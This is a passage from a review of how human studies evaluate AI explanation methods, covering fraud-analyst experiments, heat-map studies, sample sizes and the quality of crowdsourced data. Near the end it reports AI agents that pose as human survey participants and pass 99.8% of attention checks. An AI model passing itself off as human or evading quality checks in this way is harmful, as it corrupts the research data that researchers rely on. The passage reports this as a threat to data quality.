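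Partial credit makes sense, but it added little in practice. Under right-or-wrong scoring, there were no significant differences between the eight groups, which saw different combinations of explanations or none. Under loss in rank, people who saw one particular pair of explanations made significantly worse predictions on the first move (P = 0.04). The team tested several moves and measures, so this result could easily be chance. They also reanalysed an earlier study with 124 participants and found no significant differences.

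Researchers also need to compare a prediction score with the score people could get without understanding the model. At the bank, an officer who always predicted "refuse" would be right 80% of the time if the model refused 80% of the applicants in the test.

### How correct an explanation needs to be

Functionally grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula instead of using participants. One common score is correctness, also called faithfulness, which estimates how closely an explanation matches what the model used. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher score leads to better understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*.

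Their 200 online participants saw graphs of a randomly wandering line. The researchers had added a peak or a valley to each line at a random position. The simulated AI labelled the graph "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The line had other bumps of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a heat map over the graph, to know where to look. For one group, the heat map marked the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch.

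The heat map showed which part of the graph the AI had used but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
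| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse when correctness was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues think that real methods could plausibly differ in correctness by this much, 100% versus 85%.

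The researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more in people's accuracy between the 70% and 55% levels. They think this suggests a threshold below which further errors make no difference. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Either way, a developer who raised a method's score from 55% to 70% could report a large improvement that did almost nothing for users.

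Even with fully correct heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, and many of the rest scored near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The other 11 may have found it hard to put into words, or may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the AI.

The ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy. When the heat maps were 70% correct, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% correct, 37% did, although both groups could barely predict its answers. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with one another but at most 0.24 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was higher, up to 0.43, when the heat maps were fully correct.

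The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it cannot show whether poor heat maps were useless or misleading. It also defined correctness as overlap with a known region. With a real model, nobody knows that region, so developers usually estimate correctness by altering the input and watching the output. A computed score may still help them find faults in a method, but they cannot assume that a higher score means better understanding.

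### When a prediction task is a fair test

Baer and colleagues know that predicting an AI correctly may not lead to better decisions. They defend their task as a minimum requirement because an explanation that cannot help people predict a simple AI under controlled conditions is unlikely to help them decide in practice. *CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason with explanations, likewise treats understanding an AI's predictions as a prerequisite for working with it effectively.

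A prediction task can also isolate understanding. A loan officer may decide well because of long experience or good advice from the model, regardless of what the explanation adds. Baer and colleagues removed both influences by using meaningless graphs and hiding the AI's answer.

Prediction tasks also cost less than decision tasks. The saving is small with crowd workers. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2 for a seven-minute prediction session and $5 for a ten-minute decision session. The saving is much larger when the alternative is to take specialists away from their work. A team with ten candidate explanations could use a prediction task to drop the worst before asking loan officers for their time. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) trains models as stand-ins for people to narrow the options before a human study.

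This defence holds only if the real task depends on predicting the model. An auditor who wants to know which applicants a model will refuse needs to predict it. A loan officer mainly needs to notice when the model's advice is wrong, and may be able to do that without predicting the next case. Someone who sees photos of fries beside a plate of churros can tell that the AI has made a mistake, even if they don't know how it works. In the nutrition study, a team that screened explanations by prediction accuracy would have seen no reason to keep the examples over the lists.

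Participants must also need the explanation to do the task, but the explanation must not give away the answer, which is why Hase and Bansal removed explanations from their test questions. The task must not be so hard or so easy that every method gets the same score, and the study needs enough participants that a poor result is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise the screen may reject good explanations along with bad ones.

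Most importantly, somebody has to check that the same methods do well on both the proxy task and the real task. Rong and colleagues call for proxy tasks with a verified connection to actual ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that researchers build up the evidence in a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in each cell. The bank could start with one row by testing four or five explanations on its own officers, using past loans with known outcomes, and testing the same explanations on online workers with a prediction task. If the two tests ranked the explanations in a similar order, the analytics team could use the cheaper online test to screen later versions, but would still need the officers to test whichever version it wanted to install.

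## Fraud review in three successive studies

Between 2021 and 2026, the fraud-detection company Feedzai and university researchers ran three studies much like the test suggested for the bank's officers. The studies tested well-known explanation methods that others had invented. None found that explanations improved decisions, and two found that the explanations made people more confident.

### What a fraud analyst does

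In the first two studies, the analysts reviewed card payments to a large online merchant. A model gave every payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the ones in between, where the model was least certain, and a few that other rules flagged.

The analyst sees the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*). Escalation usually leads to the right answer but takes about ten minutes. Approving a fraud costs the merchant the goods and a surcharge, while rejecting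 an honest customer may lose the merchant the sale and future business.

Each explanation in these two studies listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and green if they pushed it away. The lists came from LIME, TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees, and TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for the same kind of model.

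### How Shapley values divide up a score

SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value. In an invented example, the average payment has a fraud score of 20 out of 100, and one payment scores 70 because the addresses do not match and the card is new. The model would give that payment 40 with only the mismatch known and 30 with only the new card known.

The mismatch adds 20 points if it is included first (20 to 40) and 40 points if it is included second (30 to 70), so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The new card adds 10 points if included first and 30 if second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this payment's score and the average score.

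With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which the model could learn them. For feature i out of d features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of other features and v(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

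A model usually needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the "unknown" ones. It can use zeros, averages or values from other payments, and each choice produces different scores. The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature, reaching about 18 million billion with 54 features, so programs approximate the sum or exploit the structure of the model.

### Accuracy when half of the payments are fraud

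Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional analysts who already used the system. The analysts first reviewed payments with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. They could only approve or reject each payment. Each of the first two stages used 200 payments, and each explanation method used 300. The team sampled the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

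The last column below recalculates accuracy for a fraud rate of 15%, the real rate among reviewed payments, assuming analysts would catch and block the same proportions.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per payment | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72% |
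| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79% |

The score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, almost to the level of guessing. The drop was significant at the team's 10% threshold (P = 0.08) but not at the usual 5%. Explanations recovered 5 to 9 of those points, but the recovery was not statistically significant. The abstract still states without qualification that all the explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone.

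Part of the 11-point drop in accuracy probably comes from the sampling. The published rates imply that about 46% of payments were fraudulent in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. Analysts approved at least three-quarters of payments in both stages, so the extra fraud would have lowered their accuracy even if their judgment had stayed the same. If exactly half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates would give accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a gap of about 7 points.

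The share of cases that are fraudulent, or base rate, also affects which condition looks best. At 50% fraud, analysts were most accurate with data alone. At 15%, if they judged fraudulent and legitimate payments correctly at the same rates as before, all three explanation methods would beat data alone, because accuracy would depend mostly on approving legitimate payments. Analysts who are used to seeing fraud in about one in seven reviewed payments may also have been too quick to approve when half were fraudulent.

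### A measure in dollars

Four of the first study's authors then joined researchers at Carnegie Mellon University for a second study, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, with the same merchant and three analysts. They kept the real 15% fraud rate, let analysts escalate payments and used 500 payments per condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

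Their main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but a missed fraud usually costs more than a blocked customer, and a mistake over $1,000 costs more than one over $10. The formula is

regret = [ Σ (β + δλ) · v over blocked honest payments + Σ a · v over missed frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ) · v over all honest payments

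where v is the value of each payment. The team estimated that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one (λ = 3). A blocked customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase (β = 0.5) and a 10% chance of never coming back (δ = 0.1). A missed fraud costs three times its value (a = 3).

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, nine of them from honest customers worth $400 each, so the possible revenue is $3,600. If the analyst's only mistake is to block one honest customer, the expected loss is (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, and the regret is 80/3,600, or 2.2%. If the only mistake is to miss the fraud, the loss is $300 and the regret is 8.3%, although accuracy is 90% in both cases.

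The paper has a sign error in its regret formula. It sets the weight for missed fraud to −3 and then adds it, so missing the fraud would give a regret of −8.3%, as if the merchant had made money. The minus sign is right for revenue, but regret measures lost revenue, so the weight has to be positive. The published results evidently use +3. If all payments had the same value, the error rates for analysts who saw only the data and score would give a regret of about 9.1% with +3, close to the reported 8.9%, and about −4% with −3.

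The team chose the weights after the experiment, with advice from the analysts, so it could have picked the most convenient ones. But it also tried many other combinations, varying the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times its value, and none produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

### No better decisions, and slower ones

Lower regret is better. An escalated payment counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the time.

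| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
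| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved every payment would catch no fraud but still be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, though neither figure differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

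The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (P = 0.03) but hardly changed regret. Analysts blocked fewer honest customers but missed about as much fraud as before, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake. They also spent 28 fewer seconds per payment, about 22 because they escalated fewer payments and only about 6 because they decided faster.

Adding explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy, and analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations. All three explanation methods slowed analysts down, and the effect was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Excluding escalation time, analysts took about 4 to 11 seconds longer per payment than with the score alone. The experiment itself may explain some of the slowdown, because at least some analysts checked the listed features against the data more carefully than they might have at work.

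The study cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm. With about 75 frauds per condition, even the drop in the share of frauds caught, from 49% to around 39%, could be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated statistical power for decision times but not for regret, where it matters more.

The 2022 paper describes its conclusions as drastically different from those of 2021. This is true of the score, which lowered analysts' accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The base rate of fraud alone does not explain the reversal. If half of the payments in 2022 had been fraudulent, and analysts had caught the same proportion of fraud and blocked the same proportion of legitimate payments, they would have been right about 69% of the time with the score and 65% without it, so the score would still have helped. Analysts may have behaved differently in 2022 because fraud was as rare as usual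 or because they could escalate cases, or the 2021 drop may have been partly chance.

The two studies disagree much less about explanations, since neither found that they reliably affected the quality of decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations in 2021, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

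### More confidence without better decisions

After reviewing each payment in the 2022 study, analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Analysts also rated the information as high quality more often with LIME (68%) than with the score alone (54%).

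The analysts' greater confidence should have led them to escalate fewer payments, but the escalation rate did not fall. LIME made them the most confident, but they performed no better with it.

Growing familiarity with the experiment cannot fully explain the rise in confidence, because the placebo explanations came last and confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone. Analysts rated the information in the placebo condition as worse than the data alone, although it included the same data plus a score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but this did not help them distinguish fraud from legitimate payments. A plausible list of features may reassure experts because it agrees with what they already think.

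Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a similar result from their group on a task of matching papers to reviewers. Most participants found the text highlighted by standard explanation methods helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions with it. A highlighting method the group designed did better than both the standard methods and no highlighting. That comparison was a developer-run evaluation, whereas in the fraud study the group tested only other people's methods.

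Chen and Talwalkar conclude that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". This is too broad a conclusion from two tasks, one of which used stand-ins for the real users.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether it matters how the software fills in unknown features. They compared eight variants of Shapley values, including ones that use zeros, averages, values from similar cases or the changes that would reverse the model's decision. They trained a separate neural network to produce each variant's scores, so that differences in approximation method would not distort the comparison.

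The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews in all. Each review showed a model's risk score with one of the eight variants or no explanation, in random order. Participants did not know which variant they were seeing. The screen was otherwise the same, with a bar chart of the four most important features and short written reasons. Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence.

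No variant reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios for a correct decision, compared with no explanation, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. These estimates are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, the 95% interval for their accuracy with the best variant would be about 76% to 87%. The paper reports each variant separately, but a combined estimate for all eight would test more precisely whether explanations help at all.

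Confidence rose more clearly, with odds ratios for higher confidence of 1.58, 1.55 and 1.49 for the three strongest variants, but only 1.02 for the weakest. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased" confidence is therefore a little too strong. The study had no placebo, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from merely seeing an explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The results are a reason to worry about this bias but do not measure it directly. To measure it, they would need to report how often people followed the model when it was wrong, with and without explanations.

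They also compared people's ratings with standard automated scores for explanations. None of the scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

The study is less about fraud analysts than its abstract suggests. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets was about fraud. The other four covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The study provides much better evidence of how people in general respond to these charts than the earlier studies did, but it adds little about professionals.

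### Three analysts, a fixed order and overlapping authors

The first two studies cover thousands of decisions but only three decision-makers, and interviews after the 2022 study suggest that the three analysts used explanations differently. When an explanation made sense, one analyst looked at the parts of the data it pointed to. Another stopped using explanations when they did not make sense, and the third read and checked them carefully. An average over three people who differ this much is weak evidence of how a fourth would respond. The team could not easily have recruited more analysts, because the partner organisation had only these three.

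The team could, however, have changed the order. Analysts always started with the data, then got the score and then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement with the score in 2022. Participants in the 2026 study did become faster as they reviewed more cases. Practice is less likely to account for the slowdown with explanations, since analysts saw those last and should have been faster by then.

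Even with three analysts, the researchers could have evened out the effect of practice by giving each analyst short blocks of payments in random order, some blocks with the score alone and some with each kind of explanation. The analysts would also have needed feedback to learn whether an explanation was reliable, which they normally receive at work but did not receive during the experiment.

The three studies are not independent. Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai co-wrote all of them, and the analysts in the first two were on the partner's staff. The overlap also has an advantage because the researchers knew the weaknesses of the 2021 study and published a correction to their own work.

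Feedzai did not invent LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, so it had no reputation to protect by showing that they worked. As a fraud-detection company, it could still have benefited from favourable results about explanations, but it published unfavourable ones three times, which makes the negative findings more believable. It also had an obvious interest in showing that fraud scores help, yet the 2021 paper reported that the score made analysts less accurate.

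The university researchers may have had the opposite incentive. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that realistic experiments are essential, and a result that overturned the findings of a less realistic experiment supports their case. This may be why they emphasised the contrast with the 2021 study so strongly.

### Heat maps that helped factory workers and radiologists

Experts can benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which heat maps improved people's decisions. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to see either an AI's score alone or the same score with a heat map, so comparing the groups measured the effect of adding the heat map.

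In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The AI had learned what faultless boards look like, and its heat maps coloured the parts of each image that differed from them. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one. GradCAM produced their heat maps.

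The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective cases people caught and the share of normal cases they passed. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not reward someone for passing everything.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Factory: defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4) |
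| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Radiology: lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.0 points (−4.5 to 4.4) |

With heat maps, the average factory worker caught about three more of the 28 defects and wrongly rejected about eight fewer good boards. Radiologists caught no more lesions but raised false alarms on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14. Neither group took longer with heat maps.

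The evidence that heat maps exposed the AI's mistakes is much weaker, because Senoner and colleagues used models that made only five mistakes in each experiment. Factory workers overruled 96.9% of these with heat maps and 86.4% without, a difference of about half a mistake per worker. Radiologists overruled slightly fewer with heat maps (50.8% against 57.7%). In both experiments, most of the benefit came from people accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected.

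Siemens supplied the images and the workers. Senoner and colleagues disclose that it also funded one author, Torbjørn Netland, and state that the funders had no control over the research. The published version lists EthonAI, a company in Zurich, as a present address, so at least one author may have a commercial interest in AI tools. The team preregistered the study and did not invent GradCAM, which reduces this concern, but an independent replication in another factory would still be valuable.

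### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that people could quickly check what the heat maps showed. When a score indicates that a circuit board is probably defective, a worker still has to find the defect among many small parts. The heat map shows where to look, and a missing component is easy to see once the worker looks there. The location is new information for the worker, although Senoner and colleagues say that the heat map adds none "from an AI perspective".

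A fraud analyst who reads that the addresses do not match can confirm this at once, but still can't tell whether the transaction is fraudulent, because honest people also send gifts. The mismatch was also already visible on the screen. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when checking them was much less work than solving the maze.

The models were also different. The factory AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on its own, so anything that persuaded workers to accept its advice was likely to help. Fraud analysts see only the payments the model is unsure about, so trusting its score more helps much less.

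Expertise probably does not explain the difference. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers. Sample size may explain some of it. The experiments with heat maps had 48 and 113 participants and found large effects, while the fraud studies with professionals had three participants and could have missed smaller effects.

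The two lines of research have not tested these reasons against each other. Senoner and colleagues suggest fraud detection and SHAP as subjects for future work. The analysts in the 2022 study said it would be more useful to have the important evidence in one window, explanations they could easily verify and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. A team could build a screen with these features and compare it with the score alone and with an ordinary SHAP list, using the real fraud rate, a random order and a measure of what mistakes cost. If the new screen reduced losses and the SHAP list did not, that would support the idea that experts need evidence they can check more than an explanation of the model.

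## Online participants and answers written by AI

The first two fraud studies had only three analysts. Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay members of the public to take part in studies, can supply hundreds of people who have never met the developers. This removes most personal ties between participants and developers. But researchers who recruit online often know little about their participants, may exclude many of them, and cannot be sure that a person wrote the answers.

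### Sample sizes and broad conclusions

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 XAI user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 194 (88%) gave no reason for their sample size, such as a power calculation, a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. The other 26 tended to have larger samples.

Peters and Carman found that 150 of the papers (68%) drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and that 127 of those 150 did not justify their sample size. A paper counted if it had one broad sentence, even if the rest was more careful. Some of the rewordings Peters and Carman recommend only change "users prefer" to "users preferred", so part of the 68% may reflect writing style more than overconfidence.

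Broad claims would be less worrying if they came from larger studies. Among the 126 quantitative papers, the 99 with broad conclusions tended to have larger samples, but the difference was not quite significant (P = 0.061). It became significant (P = 0.027) when Peters and Carman left out the nine papers that had not yet passed peer review. Their abstract's statement that there was "no evidence" of a link therefore depends on including those nine papers.

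Even a large sample cannot support a claim about people it does not represent. Of the 152 studies that aimed to test only lay users, 107 did not report asking participants about any technical background, which is known to affect how people see explanations. Studies still use narrow samples. The 28 human participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* were student volunteers, most of whom often used language models in their work.

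### Participants from a few rich countries

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), a companion review of 206 studies from the same search, examined where participants came from. In 99 papers (48%), the researchers did not say. Of the other 107 papers, 87 (81%) sampled only Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, 9 sampled only other countries, and 11 sampled both. Fifty-three papers included participants from the United States.

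Of these 107 papers, 75 still drew conclusions about people in general, and 63 of those 75 had sampled only the rich Western group. In 193 of the 206 papers (94%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results. Of the 34 literature reviews of the field that Peters and Carman checked, 28 did not mention that culture might affect the results, and 32 did not comment on the narrow sampling.

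The review shows that the evidence comes from few countries, but it is unclear whether results would differ elsewhere. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in countries such as India and China more often cite social roles and circumstances. Peters and Carman suspect that explanations listing a model's internal factors may therefore suit some cultures better than others. This is plausible, but none of the 206 studies tested it, and explaining a credit score is not much like explaining a person's behaviour.

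### Removing people who fail a comprehension test

Researchers who run studies online often remove participants who seem careless or confused. *CoAX*, a study of how people predict an AI's output from feature scores, removed 165 of 500 participants for failing comprehension questions and analysed the other 335 (67%). Two earlier studies it cites kept similar shares, 71% and 76%.

Removing a third of participants can change the result considerably. Suppose two groups of 100 people predict a model's output, one with an explanation and one without, and the explanation has no effect. In each group, 67 people are careful and right 80% of the time, while 33 click at random and are right 50% of the time. The group with the explanation must answer a hard screening question about it, which removes all 33 careless people. The other group gets an easier question, which removes only 10 careless people.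 The remaining participants are right 80% of the time in the first group and about 72% of the time in the second, so the explanation appears to help.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with everyone included | 70% | 70% |
| Careless people removed | 10 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
| Accuracy after the screen | 72% | 80% |

The screen raises accuracy in both groups, although nobody understands the model any better. It also creates an 8-point advantage for a useless explanation.

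CoAX is open to this problem because the screening questions depended on which explanation participants saw. One group had to identify the most important features, and another had to find the features that pushed towards a particular label. People who saw no explanations were asked neither question. The paper does not report how many people were removed from each group, so readers cannot check whether the groups were still comparable.

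The screen could hardly account for the largest difference in the study. On data about forests, people who could see feature attributions predicted 94.7% of the outputs, compared with 58.0% for people who never saw explanations, but those who saw the attributions could work out the answer by adding up the bars. The screen could more easily account for the smaller differences. The paper reports, as a general trend, that people who had trained with explanations still did significantly better once the explanations were gone. But its detailed tables show a significant difference in only one of six comparisons, 69.1% against 61.3% on data about wine. That gap is about the size of the false one in the example. The team mainly aimed to model people's reasoning, not to compare explanations, so this weakness matters less for its own conclusions than for anyone who cites the study as evidence that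 people learn from explanations.

A comprehension check is legitimate if it tests whether people understood the task, everyone answers the same questions before random assignment, and the conclusions cover only people who would pass. The bank could exclude an officer who thinks the task is to approve loans rather than to predict the model's advice. It should not exclude officers who misread the feature scores, because they will still handle applications after the bank installs the screen. Few of the data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues could say what the score axis meant, so a check based on that question would have hidden the study's main finding.

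The team must also set the rule for removing participants in advance. Otherwise it could try removing people who missed one question, then people who missed two, then people who finished quickly, and keep whichever result favours its explanation. Publishing the number removed from each group, and the result with everyone included, would let readers see how much the rule changes the result.

### How often AI writes the answers

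A participant who passes every screen may still have had a chatbot's help. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that this task is not typical of survey research. Chatbots also summarise well, so the estimate is probably a poor guide to how often participants use one when choosing between two explanations.

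AI agents can also complete a whole study alone. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as if it were a person. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. This result does not show how common such agents are in online studies.

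Several teams have since tried to measure actual use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the studies they had completed. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 13 recruitment companies, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gave AI detection tests to participants on seven platforms.

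| Source | Where | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% of 712,930 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | people suspected of using AI | 8% of 50 |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | people suspected of using AI | 84% of 49 |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | 12 companies | responses with text probably not written by a human | under 1% of about 4,800 |
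| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | a 13th company | responses flagged as possibly AI | about 16% of 400 |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* | seven platforms | people who failed AI detection tests | 6% to 41% |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. A participant who fails a detection test is not necessarily an AI, since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, and careless people at home might fail more often.

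According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study of 13 companies and created the detector it used. The study is therefore a developer-run evaluation, and Prolific has an interest in the result because it sells access to human participants. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also found little AI use on Prolific, which makes the low figure more believable. However, they could see only ChatGPT use, and most of the workers they studied also used other AI services.

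Most existing explanation studies are too old to have this problem. The reviews by Peters and Carman end in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. But of the 206 studies in the review of cultural bias, 60 recruited on Mechanical Turk and 19 on Prolific, and anyone who repeated the Mechanical Turk studies on that platform today might collect answers written mostly by chatbots.

AI help with 1% of answers on Prolific can change a group's accuracy by at most one percentage point. That would usually be negligible, but the incremental effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was about the same size. The risk is greatest if one group uses AI more than the other. This could happen because reading explanations takes time, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer studies. However, Xu and Malkin found no more AI use in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one. AI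 use can also affect ratings, since ChatGPT helped with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation, in 55% of the assisted submissions.

### Which countermeasures work

The choice of platform probably matters most. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the gap in suspected AI use between Prolific and Mechanical Turk was far larger than the effect of any countermeasure on Prolific. When Prolific participants were asked not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. The drop could be chance (P ≈ 0.12), but making the request takes almost no effort.

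Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Comprehension questions may help, since 67% of suspected AI users passed one, compared with 91% of other participants. Chatbots answered the same question correctly, so the suspected users may have clicked through it without using AI. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference in pass rates may be due more to the platform than to AI use.

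Researchers rarely discourage AI use by withholding payment. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI and researchers had made a payment decision. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers online. Of these, 44 had noticed some answers written by AI, and about six of the 44 kept those answers without treating them differently.

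Screening workers across several studies looks more promising, because 5% of Sehgal and colleagues' workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a baseline study, then inviting to the main study only those who gave good data. This also prevents the explanation being tested from affecting who is excluded, as long as the baseline study does not mention it.

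Researchers need to combine several checks to catch agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents and found that no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people best, so even a study based on multiple-choice predictions should include an open question. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written text covers only open questions, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In February 2026, Prolific added a check for agents that covers all questions. Its chief executive, Bradley, reports "100% accuracy in internal testing", but outsiders should test this claim.

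### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose, because they are cheap and always available. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study with seven language models as the participants. The study tested causal explanations, which describe what led to an AI's output, and counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. The models rated how helpful each explanation was, predicted the AI's output for new cases and stated their confidence. The cases concerned either drink-driving limits, which are familiar to most people, or the safety of an unknown chemical.

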